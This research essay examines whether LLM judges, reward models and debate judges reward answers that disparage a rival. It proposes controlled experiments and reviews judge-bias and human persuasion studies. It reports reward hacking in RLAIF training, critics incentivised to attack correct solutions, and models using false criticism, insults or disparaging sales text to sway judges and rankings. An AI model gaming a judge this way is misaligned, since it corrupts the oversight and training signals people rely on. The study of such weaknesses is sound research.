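# Do LLM judges reward disparaging a rival?

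## LLM judges, and what counts as disparaging a rival

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores answers or chooses between them, usually answers written by other language models. Developers turned to LLM judges because human raters are slow and expensive, and because most open-ended questions have no answer key that a program could check. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) established the practice in its current form in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, where they found that GPT-4's choices matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other. LLM judges now rank models on leaderboards, decide debates between models and supply the reward used to train new ones. They are also known to favour answers for reasons unrelated to quality, such as length. A less studied possibility is that a judge favours an answer because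 it disparages its competitor.

### Four remarks about a rival answer

Suppose a user asks who first walked on the Moon, and when. Answer A is "Neil Armstrong, in July 1969". Answer B is "Neil Armstrong, in July 1968", which has the year wrong. Now let the model behind answer A add one sentence about answer B:

- "The other answer gives 1968, but the landing took place in 1969."
- "The other answer gives 1968, a howler no competent source would print, but the landing took place in 1969."
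- "The other answer names the wrong astronaut."
- "The other answer is lazy and not worth your time."

The plain correction is *substantive criticism* because it identifies a real flaw that a reader can check. The charge about the astronaut is *false criticism* because it is specific and checkable but untrue (answer B correctly names Armstrong). *Disparagement* is any text that lowers a rival's standing without giving a true, checkable reason to think its answer worse. It includes both the false charge and the insult, which contains nothing to check. The contemptuous correction combines substantive criticism (its facts) with disparagement (the words about a howler).

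Hostile tone and falsehood are therefore separate properties. A filter for rudeness would let the false charge through because it is polite and delete the accurate correction because it is contemptuous.

A judge that picks answer A after reading the correction is right to do so, even if answer A is rude, because it is the better answer. The judging is flawed if the contempt raises A's chances more than the correction alone would, or if the model behind answer B calls answer A lazy and wins despite giving the wrong year.

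Argumentation theory has an account of how an insult with no content could work at all. Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026), in *Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs*, treat the personal attack as a scheme of argument: X is a bad person, therefore do not accept X's argument. Two questions test any use of the scheme, namely whether the charge is true and whether it bears on the claim at issue. Their model, which draws on the philosopher Douglas Walton, makes the acceptance of an argument A by a speaker X depend on two factors:

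Accept(A) = LogicalStatus(A) × Ethos(X)

Ethos is 1 if the audience finds the speaker credible and 0 if not. An attack that lowers it to 0 defeats the argument without addressing its content. The phrase "lazy and not worth your time" is an attack on ethos.

Under the scheme, an attack on a source can be fair. If the model behind answer B really did get half its dates wrong, that would be a reason to doubt 1968. But a judge that reads only the question and the answers can't check that record, so the remark gives it no more reason to doubt the date than the insult does.

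### What the judge reads in each protocol

In *pairwise comparison* the judge reads a question and two answers, and picks the better one or declares a tie. In *pointwise grading*, which Zheng and colleagues call single answer grading, it reads one answer and gives it a score. Pairwise comparison requires many more judgments as models are added, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Pointwise grading can miss small differences between two good answers.

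The choice between pairwise comparison and absolute scoring also affects how easily irrelevant features sway the verdict. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took answers a judge had rejected and rewrote them to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge's preference flipped in about 35% of cases under pairwise comparison and 9% under absolute scoring. The judges were four open-weight models well behind today's best, and none of the rewrites attacked the other answer, so the figures are better evidence about the protocols than about disparagement.

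In *debate*, the judge also reads an argument. In the original proposal, *AI safety via debate* (2018), two models receive the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making statements, and the judge reads the question, both answers and the whole exchange before naming a winner. The game is zero-sum, so each debater gains only what the other loses. The scheme depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

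In a common variant, one model answers a question and another criticises the answer. Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) had one model, the *solver*, solve a mathematics problem and another, the *critic*, write a critique of the visible solution. The judge read the question, solution and critique, then voted eight times on whether the solver's final answer was correct. If six votes went to the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

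That split gives the critic a reason to attack even correct solutions, whose final answers contain no true errors. In one version, the researchers instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions and raise only material flaws. In the other, they instructed it to present the strongest evidence against the solution. The reward was the same in both.

A *reward model* learns from preferences between answers and then produces a score that developers use to train another model. As *GRAM* (2025) describes the usual kind, training works on pairs, but the finished model is a function r(x, y) of a prompt x and a single response y. The standard Bradley–Terry formula links the two:

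P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts r so that the preferred answer in each pair tends to score higher. After training, the reward model scores each answer on its own, without comparing it to a rival. A remark such as "most explanations get this wrong" is one more feature of the text, and its effect on the score depends on how such phrases related to preference in the training pairs.

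Other reward models read two responses and select one. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, calls these models pairwise and distinguishes them from pointwise ones. Generative reward models, which are language models that receive both responses in a prompt, can make this kind of comparison. *GRAM* scores a single new answer by generating a reference answer and comparing the two, so the new answer is judged against a rival that its author never saw.

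*Reinforcement learning from AI feedback*, or RLAIF, uses an LLM judge's verdicts as the reward. In the version Kenton and colleagues used as a baseline, the judge reads the question and the solver's visible response, but not the solver's hidden reasoning. Training makes the solver more likely to give responses that the judge accepts. Adding a critic turns this into training by debate.

### Blind answers and visible rivals

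These protocols differ in one respect that decides what an attack can look like: whether the attacker has read the rival's answer.

| Setting | What the judge reads | Has the attacker read the rival's answer? | Form an attack can take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairwise comparison | Question and two answers | No | A dig at unnamed alternatives |
| Pointwise grading, most reward models | Question and one answer | No | The same dig, with no rival present |
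| Debate | Question, both answers, the exchange | Yes | A specific criticism, true or false, or an insult |
| Answer and critic | Question, one answer, a critique | Yes | The same |

In an ordinary pairwise comparison, neither model sees the other's reply. For example, on Chatbot Arena, the public voting site that Zheng and colleagues introduced, a user puts the same question to two anonymous models at once, and each answers separately. Larger comparisons work the same way. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models independently answer 620 questions from practising physicians, then gave a judge all eight answers to each question to rank.

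A model in that position cannot write that the other answer gives 1968. It can only write something like "most explanations get this wrong" or "many sources give the wrong year". If the warning mentions 1968 and the rival did give 1968, the judge has received a true and useful correction by luck. If the rival gave 1969, the warning may still make the model seem more careful than its rival. That is close to boasting, so it would be hard to tell from an experiment on blind answers whether judges reward disparagement or confidence.

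In a debate, the rival's text is visible and debaters are expected to attack it. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) requires each side to address every major opposing argument and treats unanswered arguments as conceded. So if debaters who attack more also win more, that would not show a flaw in the judge, which might be rewarding good rebuttals. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as a flaw. It matters just as much here that a false charge hurts the rival when the judge fails to see that it is false.

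Specific false charges made in civil language may be more worrying than open insults. A model that avoids insults can still make such charges, and a weak judge may find them harder to dismiss. Gajewska and colleagues gave five language models the character attacks from 97 exchanges in US presidential debates and compared their replies with what the candidates had said. The candidates used a logical rebuttal 59% of the time and often attacked the opponent's character in return. Most of the models kept far more rigidly to logical defences, which the researchers attribute to safety training. The study tested how models reply to attacks, not whether they attack first, and a model trained differently could behave differently.

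### The biases already on record

No published experiment appears to vary disparagement while holding everything else fixed. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the main catalogue of judge biases, lists twelve, and disparagement is not among them. Some of its tests are similar. One adds a claim to the judge's instructions that 90% of people believe a certain answer is better, and another adds an irrelevant personal detail, such as the answerer's love of pasta. But these remarks come from the experimenter rather than from a rival.

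In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models pick story ingredients from a fixed list and then score each other's picks. Labelling a set of picks "your own selection" raised its score, and labelling it "another language model" lowered it, whichever model had made it. The gap was a little over 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. If three neutral words about a source can lower an answer's score, it is at least plausible that hostile ones can too.

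Three biases have far more evidence behind them, and each can pass for a reward for disparagement.

*Position bias* is a preference for an answer because of its place in the prompt. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) forced four judges to choose between summaries of similar length. Swapping the order reversed between 24% and 53% of the choices, depending on the judge and the layout, and the judges usually favoured the summary next to the source article. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected more than 150,000 judgments from 15 judges and found that the size of the bias depends strongly on the gap in quality between the answers. Verdicts that changed with the order were also less accurate in *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), matching the reference answer 47–51% of the time, against 60–69%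 for stable verdicts. The order of speaking raises the same problem in debate, since a critic often has the last word.

*Length bias* usually means a preference for longer answers. Zarei and colleagues found that the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons, but 57% when they held all summaries to a fixed length budget. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that several recent reward models instead penalise wordiness, apparently because their developers overcorrected for the old bias. An attack adds words, so either tendency could be mistaken for a judge's opinion of the attack.

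*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, and how much of it is real is still disputed. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, all eight judges favoured their own answers even though the names of the models that wrote the answers were hidden. On average, they ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher, in a list of eight, than the other judges ranked the same answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also finds the bias when judges grade against written criteria. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared answers of equal quality across 20 models and found that more capable models were not reliably less biased.

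On the other side, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced a judge's own wrong answer with an equally wrong answer from another model and found that the judge often favoured that one too. They estimate that uncertainty on hard questions accounts for 89.6% of measured self-preference on average. Chae and colleagues likewise found that self-preference disappeared in blind scoring once they controlled for quality and for how harsh each judge was. The medical result is harder to explain in these ways because it compares rankings of the same answer. But if a model has learned something false, it will both write it and later rate it favourably, and that alone would produce some of the gap. Disparagement may therefore sway a judge less when it targets the judge's own answer than when it targets another model's.

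### Why a small preference matters

A bias that changes a few verdicts in a hundred is a minor problem on a leaderboard, but it can do more harm in training, because the model tries many responses and shifts toward whatever the judge rewards. Kenton and colleagues saw this in their baseline without a critic, where the reward kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell.

Removing one bias does not remove the pressure on a model to exploit others. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalised length while training a small language model. Its answers got shorter, as intended, but it also became overconfident and did worse on open-ended factual questions. Disparaging rivals is an easy way to sound confident, so if a judge rewards it even slightly, a developer who trains away wordiness could end up with a model that disparages rivals more.

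## How to measure whether a judge rewards disparagement

Counting attacks and wins in ordinary contests would not show whether judges reward disparagement, because the models that attack most may also write the best answers. *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma et al., 2025) put language models in competitive group discussions and told them that only one could win and that losers would be removed from the platform. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most competitive model on a measure that covered boasting, flattery, alarmist language and belittling opponents. It also topped a public leaderboard at the time. A judge that preferred its answers might have been responding to their quality, to the boasting or to the belittling.

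An experiment can separate these by keeping the wording of both answers fixed and changing only a remark that follows one of them. Researchers have used this method to study other biases. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added persuasive phrases to fixed solutions to math problems, and Ye and colleagues added emotional wording to both good and bad answers.

### One pair of answers, five remarks

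In the Moon example, answer A correctly gives July 1969 and answer B gives July 1968. Any of these remarks could follow answer A, and each is 19 words long:

| Type of remark | Text added to answer A |
|---|---|
| Accurate, civil | The other answer gives 1968, a date one year before the event, but the landing took place in 1969. |
| Accurate, hostile | The other answer gives 1968, a howler no competent source would print, but the landing took place in 1969. |
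| False, civil | The other answer names Buzz Aldrin as the first person on the Moon, but that person was Neil Armstrong. |
| Insult without a claim | The other answer is lazy, careless and not worth your time, and nobody should have to read such rubbish. |
| Neutral | The landing drew a large television audience, and people in many countries mark the anniversary with talks and exhibitions. |

The judge also sees the pair with no remark. The difference between its judgments of that version and the neutral one measures the effect of length alone.

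The two accurate remarks make the same correction and differ only in tone. If answer A wins more often with the hostile version, the judge is rewarding contempt. The false charge is as civil as the accurate civil remark, so comparing those two isolates the effect of falsehood. A judge that reads answer B can see that it names Armstrong, so the charge about Aldrin should not help answer A. If answer A wins more often with that charge than with the neutral remark, the judge is rewarding a false accusation. Comparing the insult with the neutral remark shows the effect of contempt alone. A gain from the accurate civil remark reflects good judging.

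A boast such as "this answer is careful and reliable" would also be worth testing. Insulting a rival may work only because it makes the speaker sound confident, in which case the boast should work about as well. To distinguish the two, a test could use the definitions from Ma and colleagues, who count language that belittles, mocks or insults an opponent personally as *aggressiveness*, and inflated claims about one's own proposal as *puffery*.

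A study of online shopping shows why a length control is needed. *SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested product listings with added sales text, which a program rewrote up to five times or until a language model ranked the product first. Some of the text disparaged named competitors, and in one case such text moved a car hose from tenth place to first. But the manipulated listings had a median length of 4,444 characters, against 1,240 for honest ones. When the researchers cut them to an honest length, the share that reached the top three fell from 51% to between 17.5% and 19%. This doesn't prove that length caused the higher rankings, because the cuts also removed much of the argument. Padding the honest listings with neutral text would have been a better test of length's effect.

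The rewriting also makes it hard to estimate how often ordinary disparagement would fool a model, because it selects texts that did. Researchers who want to measure the typical effect should settle the wording of their remarks before they see any verdicts.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that generic filler barely changed the judges' decisions, while an explanation borrowed from another question made them much more likely to reject an answer. A neutral remark should therefore stay on the subject, as the one about television audiences does, without giving evidence for either date.

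The judge should see every pair in both orders, to cancel position bias. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) follows the common rule of recording a win only when the same answer wins in both orders. That is sensible for ranking systems but can hide a small bias. Suppose answer A loses in both orders without an insult, but wins in one order once an insult is added. Under the rule, A still has no win, although the insult changed one of the two verdicts. Averaging the two verdicts is better because it records that change. The same study compares answers from a single underlying model so that a judge's self-preference cannot favour either one, which would work here too.

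Detecting small effects also requires many verdicts. If each remark is tested on a separate sample, detecting a rise in the win rate from 50% to 55% takes about 1,600 verdicts per remark by the usual statistical standards. Testing every remark on the same pairs reduces that number, but not to a few dozen. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), a study of how judges check whether documents are up to date, used 24 pairs and could not rule out a small effect of wording.

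### Attacks from the right side and the wrong side

Every remark in the table supports the right answer. The experiment must also let the wrong answer attack, and a simple model can then combine the results:

logit P(A wins) = α + βX

The logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. X is +1 when answer A attacks, −1 when answer B attacks and 0 when neither does. The constant α reflects how often the judge picks A when neither answer attacks, and β is how much an attack shifts the log-odds toward the answer that makes it. Liu and colleagues fitted a model of this form to human verdicts on debates about detective stories.

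A hypothetical judge picks the right answer, A, 70% of the time when neither side attacks, so α is about 0.85. If β is 0.5, A wins 79% of the time when it attacks and 59% when B attacks.

Testing attacks from both sides shows that an attack makes the judge more likely to pick the answer that contains it, whether that answer is right or wrong. The right answer's win rate rises from 70% to 79% when it contains the attack, and falls to 59% when the wrong answer does. Had the researchers tested only the first case, they might have concluded that attacks help the judge find the truth. Had they tested only the second, they might have concluded that attacks deceive it. Averaged over the two cases, the right answer wins 69% of the time, almost as often as without attacks.

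Good criticism should produce a different pattern, because it should help the right answer more than the wrong one. The model above can't represent that, since it forces the two shifts to be equal and opposite on the log-odds scale. One extra term removes the restriction:

logit P(A wins) = α + βX + δX²

X² is 1 whenever either side attacks. If A stands for the right answer, a positive δ means attacks improve the judge's accuracy overall, and a negative δ means they reduce it. A judge that favors the attacker regardless of which side is right would have a positive β and a δ near zero. Each kind of remark gets its own β and δ, and subtracting the values for neutral text removes the effect of length.

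Answer B can criticise answer A accurately only if A has a real flaw, and "Neil Armstrong, in July 1969" has none. The researchers would have to add a minor one, such as a misspelt name, and keep it there for every remark so that it affects all the comparisons equally. False criticisms are easier to write for the wrong answer, but they come in two kinds. The judge can check a claim that A names Aldrin by reading A, but checking a claim that the landing took place in 1968 requires knowledge of the date. A judge might well be swayed by one kind and not the other, so the researchers should report the results for each kind separately.

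### Swayed or informed

When a judge reads a single answer and a critic's attack on it, the judge accepts or rejects that answer rather than choosing between two. The correct rejection rate (CRR) is the share of wrong answers it rejects, and the incorrect rejection rate (IRR) is the share of right answers it rejects. An attack that raises only the CRR has helped the judge, but if it raises both rates, it may just have made the judge more likely to reject any answer.

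Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no decisions, turns the two rates into separate measures of skill and strictness. Cai and colleagues use them for judges of answers about images:

d′ = z(CRR) − z(IRR)

c = ½[z(CRR) + z(IRR)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The first measure, d′ (read "d-prime"), is *discriminability*, or how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones. The second, c, is the *criterion*, defined here so that a higher c means a stricter judge.

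The formulas come from a simple model in which the judge forms an impression of how correct each answer is. These impressions follow a bell curve, with a higher average for right answers than for wrong ones, and the judge rejects any answer that falls below a threshold. In units of standard deviations, with zero halfway between the two averages, wrong answers average −d′/2, right answers average +d′/2, and the threshold is c. The judge rejects a wrong answer with probability Φ(c + d′/2) and a right one with probability Φ(c − d′/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Since z is the inverse of Φ, applying it to the CRR gives c + d′/2, and applying it to the IRR gives c − d′/2. The difference between those two values is d′, and their average is c.

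Here is an invented judge under three conditions:

| Condition | CRR | IRR | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Attack that sways the judge | 85% | 40% | 1.29 | +0.39 |
| Criticism that informs the judge | 85% | 20% | 1.88 | +0.10 |

For the first row, z(70%) is 0.524 and z(20%) is −0.842. Their difference is 1.37 and their average is −0.16.

In both of the other rows, the judge catches 15 more wrong answers in every hundred, so wrong answers alone can't show a difference between the attack and the criticism. But the attack also makes the judge reject 20 more right answers in every hundred. Discriminability (d′) barely moves, from 1.37 to 1.29, while the criterion goes from −0.16 to +0.39, which means the attack makes the judge more inclined to reject any answer but no better at telling right from wrong. The criticism raises d′ by half a point.

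Plain accuracy can hide this, because it depends on the share of answers that are wrong. If half the answers are wrong, the attack lowers the judge's accuracy from 75% to 72.5%. If 80% are wrong, the same attack raises accuracy from 72% to 80%, because the judge rejects more answers of every kind and most of them are wrong. A developer who tested a critic on mostly wrong answers could easily mistake its harshness for skill at finding errors.

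Real judges do shift their strictness in this way. *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (2026) varied the politeness of the instructions given to eight LLM judges that rated relevance. One judge responded strongly, and most responded only a little. Where tone changed a judge's agreement with the reference ratings, a change in strictness explained the pattern better than a general improvement in telling levels of relevance apart. The rudeness was aimed at the judge, so insulting a rival answer may not have the same effect.

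*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* found a similar trade-off under a different kind of pressure. Its judges missed some problems when they relied on a record that came with the documents. A warning that the record was incomplete led three of the four judges to catch most of those problems again, but it also brought back their false alarms on decoys. Without the decoys, the warning would have looked like a clear improvement.

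Reward models that score one answer at a time need a simpler experiment, which compares the scores the same answer gets with each remark. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) notes that five of the nine tests in a standard set of judge biases don't apply to such models, because the tests change the order of the answers or refer to them by label. Similarly, the remarks would have to disparage unnamed alternatives instead of "the other answer".

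### No direct test so far

As of December 2026, searches of arXiv, the preprint server where most research on LLM judges appears, turn up no study that isolates the effect of disparagement, insult or ad hominem attack on an LLM judge. Gajewska and colleagues note that most computational work on ad hominem arguments tries to detect and classify them, which may partly explain the gap. Studies of judge bias also tend to reuse existing lists of biases. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, from October 2026, took its tests from the catalogue by Ye and colleagues, which has none for disparagement.

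Some studies show bad arguments to a model playing a judge but don't measure who wins. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026) gave simulated US Supreme Court justices an advocate's replies with planted fallacies and measured whether a justice's next remark caught the fallacy. A justice could object to a fallacy and still side with the advocate, or say nothing about it and rule the other way.

LoFa, a benchmark of resistance to fallacies, comes closest to a direct test. In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built it from 1,952 factual questions, such as which element is most abundant in the Earth's crust. For each question, they generated arguments for a wrong answer using ten fallacies, including ad hominem.

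A model first answered the question, and the trial continued only if the answer was right. The model then read the false claim with no supporting argument, and the trial ended if it accepted the claim. Otherwise, it read up to three arguments that used the same fallacy and answered the question again after each one. The score is the share of trials reaching this last stage in which the model had not switched to a wrong answer by the end. Expressing uncertainty did not count as switching.

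The six models scored between 74% and 90% against ad hominem arguments, and between 44% and 85% against straw-man arguments, which distort the opposing case and then refute the distortion. Every model resisted ad hominem arguments better, by about 4 points for DeepSeek-V3 and 42 points for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

These figures suggest that personal abuse is a fairly weak but not useless way to change a model's answer. Even at the best score, the model switched away from a correct answer in about one trial in ten. It is unclear how much of this was due to the abuse, because the ad hominem texts also repeated the wrong answer and contained invented facts, including a claim that a professor had plagiarised a school science project. No model was given three neutral texts of the same length, so persistence alone might account for some of the switches.

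The set-up also differs from judging in three relevant ways. The models answered the questions themselves rather than choosing between two answers. The insults targeted experts, teachers and others who hold the correct view, not the author of a rival answer. Every argument supported the wrong side, which provides only half of the comparison required for the signed model.

The model could already answer all the questions, which probably made the attacks easier to resist, since a judge that doesn't know the answer has less basis for rejecting them. The models are also old, with the newest, DeepSeek-V3, dating from late 2024. Average resistance within the Llama family rose from 60% for the smallest model to 77% for the largest, so current models may well do better on questions this easy.

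A straw man is close to a false criticism because it misreports what the other side said, and it can do so in civil language. If judges behave like the models in LoFa, the gap between the two fallacies suggests that a polite misrepresentation of a rival's answer would win more verdicts than an insult. But the straw-man texts also contained more argument about the question itself. The ones about oxygen included arguments about whether weight is the right measure of abundance, while the ad hominem texts were mostly abuse of geologists. The models may have given way to the extra argument rather than the misrepresentation.

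## How people judge attacks on opponents

How people react to attacks matters here because many reward models learn from human choices, and AI debate was originally designed for a human judge. Most of the research on these reactions comes from election campaigns.

### Attacks on candidates

A two-candidate election resembles a pairwise comparison, because the voter picks one side and an attack can change the voter's opinion of either. Lau, Sigelman and Rovner (2007), in *The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns*, combined 294 findings from 111 studies. Each finding compared negative ads or campaigns with positive, neutral or milder ones. The researchers expressed each result as *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. They then gave larger studies more weight and corrected for imprecise measurement. In this table, a positive number means that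 the attack helped the attacker:

| Outcome | Findings | Simple average | Average after weighting and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the target | 31 | +0.29 | +0.14 |
| Opinion of the attacker | 40 | −0.37 | −0.21 |
| Opinion of the attacker relative to the target | 10 | −0.28 | −0.13 |
| Intended vote | 27 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Actual vote | 16 | −0.14 | −0.04 |

Attacks lowered opinions of the target slightly. A *d* of 0.14 means that the average person who saw the attack rated the target lower than about 56% of the people who did not see it. Opinions of the attacker also fell in 33 of the 40 findings. Only ten studies directly measured the difference between the two candidates, and their results varied too much to show which one loses more. Attacks showed no sign of winning votes. Negative ads were somewhat easier to remember, but that would help little with a judge that can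 see both answers.

The effect on the target shrank after weighting because many of the largest effects came from the smallest studies. A small experiment on LLM judges could exaggerate the effect of disparagement in the same way.

Later experiments were much larger. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 ads on 34,000 people during the 2016 US presidential campaign, using a car insurance ad as the control. The average ad moved opinion of the candidate it featured by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Attack ads and promotional ads worked about equally well.

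Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, analysed every ad test that US campaigns, mostly Democratic ones, ran on one commercial platform in 2018 and 2020. Because they had the complete archive of 617 ads, their results are not skewed by the usual tendency to publish only successes. They found at best limited evidence that negative tone, or any other feature they examined, predicts which ads persuade. Features associated with stronger effects in the 2018 congressional and state races were not associated with stronger effects in 2020.

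Polarization Research Lab's *What the research shows* goes further than the meta-analysis and says that attackers lose more goodwill than their targets do. It also reports that fact-checking works against negative ads that contain misinformation. This is encouraging for debate, where the other side can do the fact-checking.

These averages are weak evidence about disparagement because the studies mix insults with accurate complaints about a voting record. Researchers usually call any criticism of an opponent negative. If fair criticism helps attackers and insults hurt them, the average could be close to zero even though both have an effect.

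In *Personal attacks or policy debates*, Duggan, Milazzo and colleagues (2025) distinguished personal attacks from attacks on policy. They showed 1,664 British respondents a leaflet from a fictional member of parliament and another from a challenger. The challenger's leaflet always contained some self-praise, and in some versions it also attacked the opponent's policies, background or both. The personal attacks were mild and imitated real leaflets that portray opponents as out-of-touch outsiders.

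Respondents rated the leaflet with the personal attack 1.7 points more negative, on a scale from 0 to 10, than the one with no attack. Both versions with a personal attack lowered the challenger's rating, while policy attacks had little effect on either candidate's rating. No version lowered the target's rating, and personal attacks may have raised it. The challenger's rating fell most among people who supported no party or a party other than the two in the contest.

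A person comparing two anonymous answers also has no party loyalty, so they may react more like those respondents than like a committed supporter. If so, human raters would tend to mark down an answer that insults its rival, and a reward model trained on their choices could learn to do the same. But people may hold a political candidate to standards of conduct that they would not apply to a chatbot.

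The penalty would also matter less when a critic attacks another model's answer. In an election or a pairwise comparison, a voter or judge who dislikes the attack can choose the attacker's rival. A judge who only accepts or rejects the solver's answer can trust an unpleasant critique less, but cannot otherwise penalize the critic. The small loss to the target in the meta-analysis may therefore be a better guide to that setting than the lack of any effect on votes.

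### Attacks on scientists

Voters often have opinions about the candidates before they see an attack. Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, avoided this problem by using invented or obscure scientific claims. They ran the same experiment on 439 US students and then on 199 US adults.

Each participant rated 12 such claims, mixed with 12 others included to hide the purpose of the study. Six of the claims appeared alone, and the other six each came with a different kind of attack. Participants rated each claim from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose). The instructions were to rate the truth of the claim, not the scientist or the research methods.

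In one example, a Dr Martinez reports that a chemical in a brand of foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. The table gives the attacks on that claim and the average effect of each type of attack across all 12 claims. A negative number means that support fell compared with the same claim on its own:

| Attack | What it targets | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| The study had no control group | Evidence | −0.63 | −0.57 |
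| An ethics committee found that Martinez fabricated data in this research | Evidence and person | −0.70 | −0.67 |
| An ethics committee found that Martinez fabricated data in an earlier paper | Person | −0.79 | −0.93 |
| The powder's manufacturer has paid Martinez as a consultant for over eight years | Person | −0.59 | −0.83 |
| Martinez's degree is from a university with very low standards | Person | −0.07 | −0.07 |
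| Many researchers in the field think Martinez is sloppy | Person | −0.15 | −0.12 |

Attacks citing an earlier fraud or a financial interest lowered support about as much as an attack citing a missing control group. The differences among the first four attacks were not statistically significant in either experiment. The researchers had expected attacks on the evidence to lower support more than purely personal ones.

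The remarks about the degree and about sloppiness had no significant effect. Of the six remarks, "sloppy" is the closest to the insult "lazy and not worth your time", so this is some evidence that plain abuse has little effect. It may still have a small one, because pooling the two experiments gives a drop of about 0.14 points for "sloppy" (95% interval roughly 0.03 to 0.25), which is less than a quarter of the effect of the remark about the missing control group.

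The personal attacks that worked were more specific than those that didn't, but they also alleged dishonesty rather than incompetence. Barnes and colleagues suggest that this second difference explains the result, since people may care more about a source's honesty than its ability. The fraud charges also came from an official investigation, whereas the charge of sloppiness reported only what other researchers felt. An experiment on LLM judges could separate these explanations by having one answer accuse its rival of inventing a source, misreading a source or being generally careless, with no authority behind any of the charges.

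Past fraud is a fair reason to doubt a source, so the participants were not necessarily reasoning badly. But they couldn't check the charge, so a false one would probably have swayed them just as much. A judge who doesn't know the answer is in a similar position when one debater accuses the other of making things up. However, the experiment presented the attacks as plain statements of fact from a neutral source. People might give less credit to the same charge from a rival with an obvious motive to make it.

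### Manipulated debates about detective stories

In a debate, the accusation does come from a rival. Liu and colleagues studied how people judge debates between language models, using four short detective stories with known solutions. One model accused the true culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each side presented facts from the story, made an argument and then gave a rebuttal. Neither was allowed to invent evidence. The judges read only the debate, not the story, and chose the side they thought was accusing the culprit. They earned an extra 50 cents for a correct choice.

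The researchers generated a plain debate for each of four stories. A model then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal using one of four rhetorical interventions and left everything else unchanged. Each intervention was applied to the side accusing the culprit and to the side accusing the innocent suspect, in two versions each, which produced 64 manipulated debates. The analysis covered 369 participants, who each judged one debate, either plain or manipulated.

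| Intervention | What the manipulated side does | Shift toward that side, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Keeps measuring later evidence against one early point | +9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Uses a flawed form of reasoning | +7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Describes ordinary facts in legal or technical language | +7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | Adds a further reason and supporting facts | +11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

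All four estimates favour the manipulated side, but none is statistically significant alone. Together, the interventions shifted verdicts toward that side by 8.6 points (p = .002), with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The first speaker was chosen by 66.9% of participants when that side was manipulated and by 49.7% when the other side was. The 8.6-point estimate, which comes from the signed model described earlier, is half the difference between these percentages.

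There are two reasons to be careful with the pooled result. The verbosity intervention added real evidence from the story, so participants may have had a good reason to find that side more convincing, and that intervention also produced the largest of the four estimates.

In the plain debates, 70.8% of participants chose the first speaker, slightly more than when that speaker was manipulated. Only 72 people judged plain debates, so the true figure could easily be ten points lower. If 70.8% is accurate, the interventions helped the second speaker a great deal and did nothing for the first. The gap between the two manipulated conditions is better evidence that the interventions had an effect than either condition's difference from the plain debates.

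The participants were also poor judges, identifying the culprit about 51% of the time in both the plain and the manipulated debates, which is little better than guessing. The interventions supported the right side as often as the wrong one, so average accuracy did not fall. People who can barely tell which side is right may be unusually easy to sway, so a judge with better access to the facts could be harder to sway.

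Liu and colleagues also report that participants were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. They interpret this as an advantage for the first speaker. However, the culprit's accuser spoke first in the same two stories throughout the experiment, so the difference could arise because the evidence in those stories pointed more clearly to the culprit.

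### Noticing the manipulation

After giving their verdicts, participants said whether they had noticed biased debating and which side seemed more biased. In the manipulated debates, 55% reported noticing some bias, compared with 49% in debates with no added manipulation. Only 30% of those who read a manipulated debate correctly identified the more biased side.

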